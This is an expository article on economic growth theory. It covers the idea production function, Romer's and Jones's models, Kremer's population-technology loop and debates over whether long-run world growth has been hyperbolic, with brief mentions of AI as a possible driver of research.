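# Economic growth when research effort rises and ideas get harder to find

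## Growth, ideas and research: the terms and the basic equation

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. Economists usually measure it by output per person, which is gross domestic product (the value of everything a country produces in a year) divided by population. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, and growth has been remarkably steady apart from a dip and rebound around the Great Depression and the Second World War. Electric lighting, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived in that time. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones as remarking that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

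American research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper also finds that doubling the density of computer chips takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Economic growth has not sped up much, though it should have if researchers produce the ideas behind it. The usual explanation is that ideas get harder to find, so a much larger research workforce only just keeps up the old pace.

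If growth depends on ever more research, it will slow if the world runs short of new researchers, and it could speed up if machines do the research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects the tasks that machines cannot yet do to delay it. Economists who disagree about this mostly use the same few equations, and much of their disagreement is about the size of the exponents.

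### Output, inputs and the remainder

Growth rates compound. At 2 per cent a year, income doubles about every 35 years and rises almost twentyfold in 150 years, whereas at 1 per cent it rises by a factor of about 4.5 over the same period.

To ask where growth comes from, economists write output as a function of what goes into it, the production function. A common form is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, and A is the stock of ideas, or technology: the level of knowledge that makes labour and capital more productive. The exponent α, often about one third, sets how strongly output responds to capital. With α at one third, 10 per cent more capital raises output by about 3 per cent, and 10 per cent more labour raises it by between 6 and 7 per cent.

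Capital cannot keep income per person rising by itself, because a second machine helps a worker less than the first did. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, shows that growth based only on more capital per worker slows to zero unless machines can readily replace workers. Lasting growth in income per person therefore generally requires A to keep rising.

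Economists cannot observe A directly, so they infer its growth through growth accounting. They subtract the part of output growth explained by measured capital and labour, and call the remainder the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose output grows by 3 per cent a year, capital by 3 and labour by 1. With α at one third, capital explains 1 point and labour two thirds of a point, which leaves about 1.3 points for TFP. The figure depends on the units chosen for A. Many studies attach A to labour alone, writing Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α). In these "labour-augmenting" units, the same 1.3 points become 2, which equals the growth of output per worker in this example. Two studies of the same economy can therefore report TFP growth rates of which one is 50 per cent higher than the other, solely because they use different units.

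TFP also reflects things other than ideas. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, splits it into the stock of ideas and a term for misallocation, the loss from having workers and capital in the wrong firms or occupations. TFP in Italy and Spain fell for two decades. Their stock of ideas had clearly not shrunk, so Jones attributes the fall to worsening misallocation. But reducing misallocation can raise TFP only until none is left, so over long periods economists usually use TFP as a proxy for ideas.

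### Why ideas differ from machines

An idea is nonrival, meaning that everyone can use it at once without using it up, whereas a machine is rival because while one worker uses it, another cannot. Paul Romer built the modern theory of growth on nonrivalry in 1990 and shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for the work. Jones gives the example that a million workers need a million computers to have one each, but a programmer needs to write the spreadsheet program only once.

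To double a factory's output, its owner can build a second factory on identical land, with identical machines and workers. The owner does not have to invent the product again, because both factories can use the same blueprint. Doubling K and L therefore doubles Y and leaves output per person unchanged. This property is called constant returns to scale. Doubling A as well quadruples output, so output per person doubles. Ideas and rival inputs together have increasing returns.

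Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital per person. A country of ten million people and a country of a billion each get the full benefit of a better rice variety. The larger country can put more people to work on finding the next one, which is how the number of researchers affects everyone's income.

Increasing returns make ideas hard to pay for. If every firm paid capital and labour what each adds to output, those payments would use up all the output and leave nothing for the inventor. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovating firms keep, on average, only about 2 per cent of the value they create. Ideas also cross borders, so the research effort that drives one country's growth is closer to the world's than to its own. Jones points out that nobody thinks Luxembourg grows only on what its own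 researchers discover.

### The idea production function

Research effort, R, is the quantity of research input. Economists count researchers, or they divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers, because a dollar buys less of a researcher's time as wages rise. Either way the count probably runs low: the work of starting a new firm, for instance, seldom gets into it. The idea production function ties R to the growth of ideas:

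growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication, since researchers working at the same time may pursue the same discovery or get in each other's way. It is the share of a proportional rise in simultaneous research that becomes extra progress, and is at most 1 here. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth if λ = 1, but multiplies it by about 1.41 if λ = 0.5.

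The exponent β (beta) measures how strongly a larger stock of ideas slows further progress. At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth from a given research effort. At β = 3, roughly the value that fits the American economy if λ is 1, doubling A cuts that growth to an eighth.

Suppose an economy has 100,000 researchers and its stock of ideas, A, grows by 1 per cent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3. If it hires another 100,000 researchers, growth jumps to 2 per cent. Ideas now accumulate faster, and each one makes the next harder to find. Once A has risen by 26 per cent, the difficulty term has doubled (1.26 cubed is about 2), and growth is back to 1 per cent even with twice as many researchers. If λ were 0.5, growth would jump only to 1.41 per cent, and it would return to 1 per cent once A had risen by 12 per cent.

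The ratio of the exponents, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. It is the number of times technology eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the first version of the example r is one third, so doubling A takes three doublings of research, an eightfold rise. In the second r is one sixth, so doubling A takes a 64-fold rise. Both β and r depend on the units of A. With α at one third, a β of 3 for labour-augmenting TFP is equivalent to a β of 4.5 for the other kind of TFP, so estimates of 3 and 4.5 can be consistent.

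Older papers, and some new ones, write the equation for the absolute increase in ideas per year, dA/dt, in place of the percentage increase. Multiplying both sides by A gives

dA/dt = constant × R^λ × A^φ, with φ = 1 − β

so that β = 3 becomes φ = −2, and r becomes λ/(1 − φ). Trammell and Korinek use this form, with the further difference that their labour-augmenting technology has the letter B. The φ notation is handy for separating two senses in which ideas might get harder to find. When φ lies between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help researchers to add more in absolute terms each year, but too little more to keep the percentage growth steady. When φ is below 0, even the absolute additions shrink. Many economists talk of "standing on shoulders" in the one case and "fishing out" in the other, and in terms of β the line between them is at 1. The line that matters for long-run growth is at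 β = 0.

When β is 0, difficulty never rises, and constant research effort yields constant exponential growth indefinitely. Models of this type are called fully endogenous. When β is above 0, models are called semi-endogenous, and constant research effort yields growth that fades. In the example, the 200,000 researchers will produce less than 1 per cent growth as A rises. To keep ideas growing at 1 per cent, the economy would have to increase its research effort by 3 per cent every year, a requirement central to the model Jones published in 1995. An economy that does this is on a balanced growth path, on which every quantity grows at its own constant rate. These rates can differ, as they do here for research (3 per cent) and ideas (1 per cent), and some can be zero.

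### Higher income, faster growth and ever-faster growth

Suppose income per person is growing at 2 per cent a year, which multiplies it by 2.7 over fifty years, and a new technology arrives. The technology might raise growth to 3 per cent for ten years, after which growth returns to 2 per cent. Income then stays about a tenth higher than it would otherwise have been, and the fifty-year multiple is 3.0. Economists call this a level effect. If the technology raises growth to 3 per cent permanently, that is a growth effect, and the multiple is 4.5. Growth might instead rise by a tenth of a percentage point every year, indefinitely, in which case the multiple is 9.5 and the economy is growing at 7 per cent by the fiftieth year.

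For the first ten years the level effect and the growth effect are identical. The accelerating economy looks weaker than either because its growth reaches 3 per cent only in the tenth year. Two forecasters with quite different theories can therefore agree on the next decade, and they could not tell from a decade of data who was right. For this reason, Trammell and Korinek's summary of what models imply about AI distinguishes a shift of the output path up or down, a change in the long-run growth rate, and two kinds of "growth explosion" in which the rate rises without limit.

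When β is above 0 in the idea production function, a one-off rise in research has a level effect, which means it permanently raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If research effort grows by 3 per cent a year in the earlier economy with λ = 1 and β = 3, ideas grow by 1 per cent a year in the long run. If the number of researchers doubles once and then resumes growing at 3 per cent, the growth of ideas jumps to 2 per cent and gradually falls back towards 1, and technology ends up 26 per cent above its old path. If β were 0, doubling a constant research effort would permanently double the growth rate, and a steady increase in researchers would make the growth rate keep rising.

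A level effect can be large. Jones calculates how long an economy whose ideas grow by 2 per cent a year takes to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1 per cent. It takes 14 years if β = 3, and 203 years if β = 0.2, the value that fits the history of computer chips. Any change that must eventually stop, such as a rising share of the population in research or more years of schooling per person, can likewise raise growth for generations, though not for ever.

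### The shapes of growth

All three kinds of outcome fit into one equation for how fast technology grows given how much of it there already is:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+ε)

where k is a constant. At ε = 0 the yearly increase is proportional to A, and the result is exponential growth, at the same percentage every year. Below 0 growth is slower than exponential: A still rises without limit, but the percentage falls. Above 0 the percentage rises as A rises and growth is hyperbolic, which means that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

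The idea production function determines ε. If research effort is constant, ε = −β, so growth is slower than exponential whenever β is above 0. If research effort rises in proportion to A, ε = λ − β, which is positive exactly when r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses this second case for AI systems that do the research on their own successors. It uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, so when λ = 1 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 while the ratio λ/β is 2. Under either definition, growth is hyperbolic when r is above 1.

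Double-exponential growth lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and the equation with ε cannot produce it. If dA/dt = k × A × log A, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but A stays finite at every date. Ord suggests that this could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

Each curve starts at a growth rate of 2 per cent a year to show how far they diverge. In the double-exponential row, the growth rate itself rises by 2 per cent a year.

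| Shape | First doubling of A | Second doubling | Third doubling | A after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential (ε = −1) | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 2 times |
| Exponential (ε = 0) | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years | 2.7 times |
| Double-exponential | 26 years | 17 years | 13 years | 5.6 times |
| Hyperbolic (ε = 1) | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6 years | infinite |

In the hyperbolic row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + ... sums to 50 years, and A becomes infinite at that point. Double-exponential doublings also get shorter, but in the long run they shrink only like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. Ord's general test is to add up the time that each small increase in A takes, as A rises without limit, and see whether the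 total is finite.

Hyperbolic growth can take a long time to reach infinity. Starting from 2 per cent growth, it takes 50 years with an ε of 1 but 500 years with an ε of 0.1, and in the second case the growth rate takes 250 years to double. Growth can also accelerate without being hyperbolic. Ord notes that if some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next, 30 the one after and so on, it would outgrow every exponential without reaching infinity at any date.

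American output per person has grown almost exponentially since 1870, but the growth rate of world output per person has risen since 1500. Trammell and Korinek conclude that constant growth belongs to particular countries over a particular period and is "not a fact of nature". Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He treats the date when the model gives an infinite value as physicists treat a singularity in their equations, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then, such as a ceiling on A or a minimum time for each round of improvement. A hyperbola can still describe the years before that date better than an exponential does, and those years may contain most of the growth.

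## 1990 to 1993: models in which more people and more research speed up growth

Until the late 1980s, most growth models took the rise of A as given. In the standard model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the economy, so nothing firms or governments do can change long-run growth. In Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), A instead rises because people do research, and they do it because it pays.

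### Why firms pay for research

If rivals could freely copy a new design, nobody could earn back the cost of creating it, so inventors in Romer's model receive patents. Skilled people design new capital goods and sell each design to a manufacturer, who becomes the only producer of that good and charges more than it costs to make. Manufacturers bid against one another, so the price of a design rises to the present value of the future monopoly profit. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a design that earns $1 million a year forever sells for $20 million. At 10 per cent it sells for $10 million, and fewer people find research worthwhile.

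The patent stops others from making the good, but anyone may study the patent and learn from it while inventing something different. Later inventors pay nothing for this help, so the price of a design does not reflect it. The manufacturer also captures only part of what the good is worth to its users. For both reasons, the economy in Romer's model does less research than would be best.

In Romer's model, patents never expire and new goods never make old ones obsolete. In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt instead treat each innovation as a better version of an existing product, and its owner earns monopoly profits only until somebody improves on it. Firms that expect a lot of research in the future expect a short monopoly, so they spend less on research now. Each innovator also takes over the previous one's profits, which benefits the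 innovator but not the economy, so firms can do too much research as well as too little.

### Growth in proportion to research effort

Romer's equation for ideas is

growth rate of A = δ × R

where δ (delta) is a constant and R is the skilled labour in research. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0. Each new design makes later researchers more productive, by just enough to keep percentage growth constant.

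Romer acknowledged how much depends on β being 0, calling unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". In his economy, the wages of skilled people in manufacturing rise in step with A. If researchers' productivity rose more slowly than A, skilled people would leave research for manufacturing and growth would slow. He chose β = 0 partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

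With β at 0, a larger research workforce means permanently faster growth, which economists call the scale effect. Romer held the number of skilled people constant, so his economy grows at a constant rate. If research effort instead rises by 3 per cent a year, so does the growth rate. Growth is then double-exponential, with a rate that starts at 1 per cent reaching 2 per cent after 23 years, 4 per cent after 47 and 19 per cent after a century. Growth did not accelerate like this in the twentieth century, and Jones built his 1995 model to fit that fact.

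In Romer's model, growth depends on the number of skilled people, not the total population. Extra unskilled workers make each new capital good more profitable, which encourages research, but they also raise the wages of skilled people in manufacturing, which draws them away from research. The two effects cancel exactly in Romer's equations, though he warned that slightly different equations would make extra unskilled workers either increase or reduce research. Extra skilled people raise growth more than in proportion, because an economy with too few of them does no research. Two identical economies that have always traded and shared ideas therefore grow more than twice as fast as either would alone.

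As evidence, Romer cited Kenneth Sokoloff's work on American counties in the early nineteenth century. After a new canal or a dredged river connected a county to water transport, its inhabitants took out many more patents. This supports the claim that larger markets encourage invention, but it does not help determine whether β is 0, because a burst of patents is as consistent with a one-time gain in the level of technology as with a lasting rise in its growth rate.

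### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Most growth economists thought the scale effect counted against their models, since populous countries such as India and China were poor. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, replied that ideas cross borders. Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, so the number of Belgian inventors matters little. A scale effect should instead appear in the world as a whole over a very long time, or in comparisons between regions that had no contact with each other.

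His model starts with farming on a fixed amount of land. Let N be population and θ (theta) the share of output that goes to land, which Kremer puts at a third at most. With the quantity of land set to 1, output is

Y = A × N^(1−θ)

and income per person is A / N^θ. More people on the same land are poorer, unless technology improves.

Kremer then adds the assumption of Thomas Malthus, the English economist who wrote in 1798 that population grows until food runs short. When income per person is above some level, which Kremer writes as ȳ, population rises, and when it is below that level population falls. Population therefore settles where income equals ȳ:

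N = (A / ȳ)^(1/θ)

If θ is one third, a 10 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises the population by 33 per cent (1.1 cubed) and leaves income per person unchanged. In general, population grows 1/θ times as fast as technology.

The last assumption is that every person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Ideas are nonrival, so everyone can use each invention, and

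growth rate of A = c × N

with c a constant. This is Romer's equation with the whole population in place of the researchers. Putting the pieces together gives

growth rate of N = b × N, where b = c/θ

so population growth is proportional to population.

To solve the equation, write it as dN/dt = b × N² and consider 1/N. It falls by the same amount, b, every year. If population starts at N₀, then after t years

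N = N₀ / (1 − b × N₀ × t)

Population doubles when 1/N has halved, which takes 1/(2bN₀) years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, because it starts from twice the population. The doubling times add up to 1/(bN₀) years, at which point the equation gives an infinite population. This is the hyperbolic case ε = 1, with population in place of A.

Population growth can keep accelerating even if ideas become somewhat harder to find. If Kremer's research equation includes λ and β, the growth rate of population is proportional to N raised to the power λ − βθ, where θ is land's share. Growth is hyperbolic whenever that power is above 0. When land's share is a third, β has only a third of its usual weight, because a 1% improvement in technology raises the number of inventors by 3%.

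### A million years of population figures

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million B.C. to 1990. The estimates come from the ecologist Edward Deevey for dates before 10,000 B.C., from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for 10,000 B.C. to 1900, and mainly from the United Nations for later dates. Population rises from 125,000 at the start of the series to 4 million in 10,000 B.C., 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500, 900 million in 1800 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Growth averaged less than a thousandth of 1 per cent a year before 10,000 B.C., 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. It was about 2 per cent in the 1960s.

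Kremer fitted a straight line relating the population growth rate in each of 37 periods to the population at the start of the period. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, give or take about 0.05, and the line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. If technology had improved at a rate that did not depend on population, the line would have been flat. He got a similar slope using only data after 200 B.C., and a positive slope from three other sets of world estimates. When he let the exponent on population vary, his estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4.

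Kremer argued that random errors in the old population figures would make the pattern he found harder to detect. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly, which is the reverse of what he found. He was more worried that non-random errors had produced a false pattern, since the people who compiled the figures may have filled gaps using their own theories. But he judged that McEvedy and Jones had a different theory from his, in which population jumps after a great invention and then levels off.

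Kremer rejected the alternative that technology accelerated by itself, regardless of population. A model in which people have no effect on ideas could reproduce the history of population only if β were about −3, so that each doubling of A made its growth eight times faster. A had doubled since the Second World War, and growth had not risen eightfold. Kremer could not exclude a third possibility, that the acceleration came from a string of separate historical accidents, and argued only that his simple model made this explanation unnecessary.

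### Land masses cut off after the ice age

About 12,000 years ago, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the continents. Kremer treated the separation as a natural experiment. People in each region had started with similar technology and spread out roughly in proportion to the land, so the largest region held the most inventors and should have advanced the furthest by 1500, when Europeans re-established contact.

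Kremer chose b to match the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), and the last column of the table gives the density that the equation then yields for each region.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

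Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, a far smaller island near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if size had no effect, the chance of all five places falling in the order of their land area would be 1 in 120.

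That calculation assumes that every order is equally likely if population doesn't matter. But larger land masses also have more varied climates and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and those advantages would produce the same ranking. The equation also fits the data only partly. It predicts a population density for the Americas of about a sixth of the actual figure, and for the Old World it requires a value of b more than six times the one from the population regressions. Kremer attributed the gap partly to land quality, his low figure for population in 10,000 B.C. and slow contact across the Sahara. The comparison is good evidence that isolation is bad for technology, but weaker evidence for the exact form of Kremer's equation.

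### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted a hyperbola to population, using 24 estimates that spanned 2,000 years. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, their curve became infinite in late 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. They chose Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday, and titled their article "Doomsday". The date has now passed. Their curve gave more than 25 billion people for 2020, while the United Nations counted 8.2 billion in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

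Kremer's equation also went wrong, and recently. With his slope of 0.52, it gives these doubling times for world population, next to the approximate real ones:

| World population | Kremer's equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 95 years | 110 years |
| 2 to 4 billion | 48 years | 44 years |
| 4 to 8 billion | 24 years | 48 years |

Kremer knew in 1993 that growth had begun to slow, and the fuller version of his model explains why. Population cannot adjust instantly to better technology, because people can have children only so fast. Income per person grows at the growth rate of technology, A, minus θ times the growth rate of population. World population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year, so with θ at one third, income per person must rise once A grows by more than about 0.7 per cent a year. As population grew, technology grew faster until it passed that rate,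 and people began to get richer.

Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children. Kremer cited several explanations: higher wages mean parents give up more income for the time they spend raising a child, parents invest more in educating each child, and women's work becomes more valuable. Demographers call the shift from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and then fell by half. Higher output now mostly raises incomes instead of population, so better technology no longer leads to more inventors.

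Without the loop, a stable population keeps ideas growing at a constant rate only if β is 0. Kremer took the case where β is above 0 from an unpublished 1992 paper by Jones and noted that it fits the steady growth of the post-war decades.

### Whether growth accelerated for ten thousand years

Kremer used population data, but Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, because he considered it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 B.C. at $1.6 billion (4 million people each living on $400 a year in 1990 dollars) and ends in 2019 at $74 trillion.

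Roodman used an equation in which the growth rate may rise with the size of the economy and random shocks to output affect everything after them. For example, inventing the wheel a thousand years earlier would also bring later breakthroughs forward. He fitted the equation to the series and ran it thousands of times. The fitted ε is about 0.55, so growth accelerates less sharply than in Kremer's model but is still hyperbolic. Starting from 2019, output becomes infinite in 2047 in the median run, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The model's chance of never reaching infinity was 1 in 10^69, but this assumes that the form of the equation is correct, so it is a poor guide to the real future.

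To check the fit, Roodman fitted the equation to the data up to a given date, simulated growth to the next data point and noted where the real figure fell among the simulations. If the equation were right, the real figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 fell at low percentiles. Growth was faster than the earlier trend predicted in the nineteenth century and has been slower than predicted in recent decades, so a smooth acceleration with random shocks does not describe the industrial era well.

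The economist Robin Hanson (2000) had earlier described the same history as a sequence of exponential phases (hunting, farming and industry), each with a constant growth rate far higher than the one before. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that if growth comes in phases, the world would grow more slowly than on a continuous hyperbola while the current phase lasts, but might then enter a new and much faster one.

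All of these studies rest on much the same numbers, so agreement between Kremer, Hanson and Roodman about the distant past is not independent confirmation. Hanson took his series from DeLong (1998), who multiplied Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person. For centuries without good income data, DeLong inferred income from population growth. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so changes in world output before then mostly reflect changes in population. Angus Maddison's widely used estimates also rely on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's review of the sources, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

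In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 B.C. derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He then fitted the growth rate to a power of population, using only data up to 1700, and got a power between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's value of 1 and includes 0, which gives exponential growth. It also allows a milder hyperbola, since any power above 0 gives one, and its upper end is just below Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel concluded that growth clearly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. Even the rise in population between 1500 and 1800 may be due in good part to a single event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

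He also questioned the model itself. Kremer had found that λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6 fit both ancient population and modern growth, but he assumed that modern research effort grows only as fast as population, at 1 per cent a year. Research effort has grown several times faster than that, which implies a much larger β. In Kremer's units, recent American experience gives a β of about 4.5 if λ is 1. The power λ − βθ is then −0.5, so population growth would have slowed as population rose. Garfinkel argues more generally that the model may no longer yield hyperbolic growth when its parameters come from recent data. One reply is that the modern β may not hold for ancient farmers, who had no laboratories and had made far fewer of the easy discoveries.

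Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the comments. If population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have multiplied it by 13,000 over the previous 10,000 years. In Kremer's series it multiplied by only about 42, so growth must have been much slower before the year 1. Christiano conceded that this argument depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. If that estimate is too low and population merely doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, and most of the evidence for early acceleration disappears. He still thought continuous acceleration more plausible, because a model with three separate phases needs more adjustable numbers and fits the good data after 1500 poorly. Garfinkel answered that foraging, farming and industrial economies work so differently that separate phases would not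 be surprising.

Nobody has since settled the matter with better data. Holden Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating trend in his own arguments about AI, reviewed the exchange in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes and called the evidence a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit to that trend. Growth was clearly faster in the last three centuries than in the previous ten thousand years. Whether it had also been speeding up between the first farmers and 1500 depends on population figures that could easily be wrong by half.

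The steady growth of rich countries since the late nineteenth century is compatible with the loop. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that models of ideas, together with the demographic transition, explain both the long acceleration and 150 years of constant growth in income per person at the technological frontier. As he explains in his note *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, β is above 0 in the most plausible models, so exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population, and faster-than-exponential growth needs output that produces more people. Since about 1880 higher output has not produced more people, so those models predict no acceleration. On this view, past acceleration is a reason to expect more of it only if something restores the link from output to researchers, as machines that did research would.

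## 1995: Jones's model, in which research must keep growing to hold growth steady

Romer's equation makes the growth rate of ideas proportional to research effort, so data on the number of researchers and on growth are enough to test it. By the early 1990s, rich countries had decades of such data. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, compared the two and judged the equation "wildly at odds with empirical evidence".

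### Five times the researchers, the same growth

Jones first checked how steady growth had been. He imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American output per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. That forecast is only about 5 per cent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 per cent a year before 1929 and 1.75 per cent after.

Jones used this steadiness to test theories in which a permanent change in some variable changes growth permanently. For such a theory to hold, either the variable must have hardly moved or other changes must have cancelled its effect. Yet most of the variables that economists had proposed had moved a long way, usually in the direction that should raise growth. The average American adult had 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. Investment in equipment rose from just over 4 per cent of GDP to more than 7 per cent in the United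 States, France, Germany and Britain, and more steeply in Japan, while growth rates in those countries stayed flat or fell. Jones estimated that a lasting one-point rise in the investment rate affects growth for at most eight to ten years and leaves output a little over 1 per cent higher. That result counts against an older family of theories, AK models, in which capital (broadly defined) has no diminishing returns and more investment raises growth permanently.

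The prediction that growth rises with research effort fails by a much wider margin. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s, a rise of about 4 per cent a year. Japan's number more than tripled between 1965 and 1987, and the French and German numbers also climbed steeply. Over the same years TFP growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan. Under Romer's equation, a fivefold increase in researchers should have raised growth from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. Even allowing for duplication, with λ = 0.5 and β still at 0, growth should have more than doubled. The number of American researchers kept rising after Jones's data end. The National Science Foundation's table *Scientists and engineers primarily engaged in research and development activities* lists 895,700 in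 1987 and 1,261,200 in 1999.

The growth figures are less precise than the straight line suggests. Output swings so much from year to year that Jones's 95 per cent interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. American growth could therefore have doubled without the change being statistically significant, though a fivefold rise is very unlikely. Growth in other rich countries was also less steady than in the United States. Of the fourteen countries he examined, six grew significantly faster after 1950 than before 1930. All of the six except Australia had suffered badly in the Second World War, and Jones attributed their faster growth to rebuilding, since growth in most of them then declined.

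Research effort rose steeply in all four countries, so their total rose steeply too. The total matters because ideas cross borders, and a defender of Romer's equation could object to counting only one country's researchers. Jones could not see how adding more countries would reverse the rise. The defender could also suppose that some hidden force was dragging productivity down, but that force would have to grow exponentially, at just the right pace, to cancel the exponential rise in research. Jones called this kind of explanation "intellectually unpleasant".

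### The long-run growth rate

*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) kept most of Romer's model, including the firms that do research because patents make it profitable, but changed the exponent on the stock of ideas so that β is above 0. The long-run growth rate then follows from the idea production function in a few lines.

Write g for the growth rate of ideas and m for the growth rate of research effort. The function is

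g = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

and taking logarithms gives

ln g = constant + λ × ln R − β × ln A

As time passes, ln R rises at the rate m and ln A at the rate g. The growth rate g therefore itself grows at the rate λm − βg, and so

dg/dt = g × (λm − βg)

Inside the bracket, λm is the push from extra research and βg is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. When research grows at a constant rate, push and drag balance at

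g = (λ/β) × m = r × m

If ideas grow faster than r × m, the increasing difficulty of finding them outweighs the growth in research, and g falls. If ideas grow more slowly than r × m, g rises. So g moves toward r × m from any starting point.

In Jones's model, steady growth in research produces steady growth in ideas, whereas in Romer's model it produces accelerating growth. If research growth in Jones's model rises from 4 to 8 per cent a year and stays there, the growth rate of ideas doubles over some decades and then levels off. For growth to keep accelerating, the growth rate of research must keep rising.

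Even with β above 0, A rises without limit in this model, so ideas do not run out. There is also an old argument that the supply of possible ideas is practically endless. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, points out that twenty steps in making a computer chip can be put in about 2 × 10^18 different orders, more than the number of seconds since the universe began. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked how many such combinations are like chicken ice cream. If useful ideas are rare among the possible ones, researchers need more and more effort to find each one but never reach the last.

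### How fast growth settles

Bloom and colleagues' later estimates for the whole American economy imply that r is 0.32, which makes β about 3.1 if λ is 1. With these values, if research grows by 4 per cent a year, about the American pace in Jones's data, ideas grow by 1.28 per cent a year.

Suppose the number of researchers doubles overnight and then goes back to growing by 4 per cent a year. The level effect takes decades to build up.

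| Years after the doubling | Growth of ideas (% a year) | Technology compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 | the same |
| 10 | 1.93 | 10% higher |
| 17 | 1.71 | 14% higher |
| 35 | 1.46 | 20% higher |
| 70 | 1.32 | 24% higher |
| Eventually | 1.28 | 25% higher |

The final gain is a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. More than half of it occurs in the first 17 years, but growth is still visibly above its long-run rate after 35 years.

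The speed is easiest to see in the reciprocal, 1/g, because the equation for g turns into

d(1/g)/dt = β − λm × (1/g)

The gap between 1/g and its long-run value shrinks by the fraction λm every year. With λ = 1 and research growing by 4 per cent a year, half of the gap closes in ln 2 / 0.04, or about 17 years. The gap between g and its own long-run value also halves in about 17 years if it is small. If g starts far above its long-run value, the gap closes somewhat faster, and in the table two thirds of it has gone after 17 years.

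Knowing r is enough to work out where the economy will end up, but the time it takes to get there also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 and β is about 1.6, r is still 0.32, and the doubling still raises technology by 25 per cent in the end. But the growth rate jumps by only 41 per cent at first, and half of a small gap takes 35 years to close.

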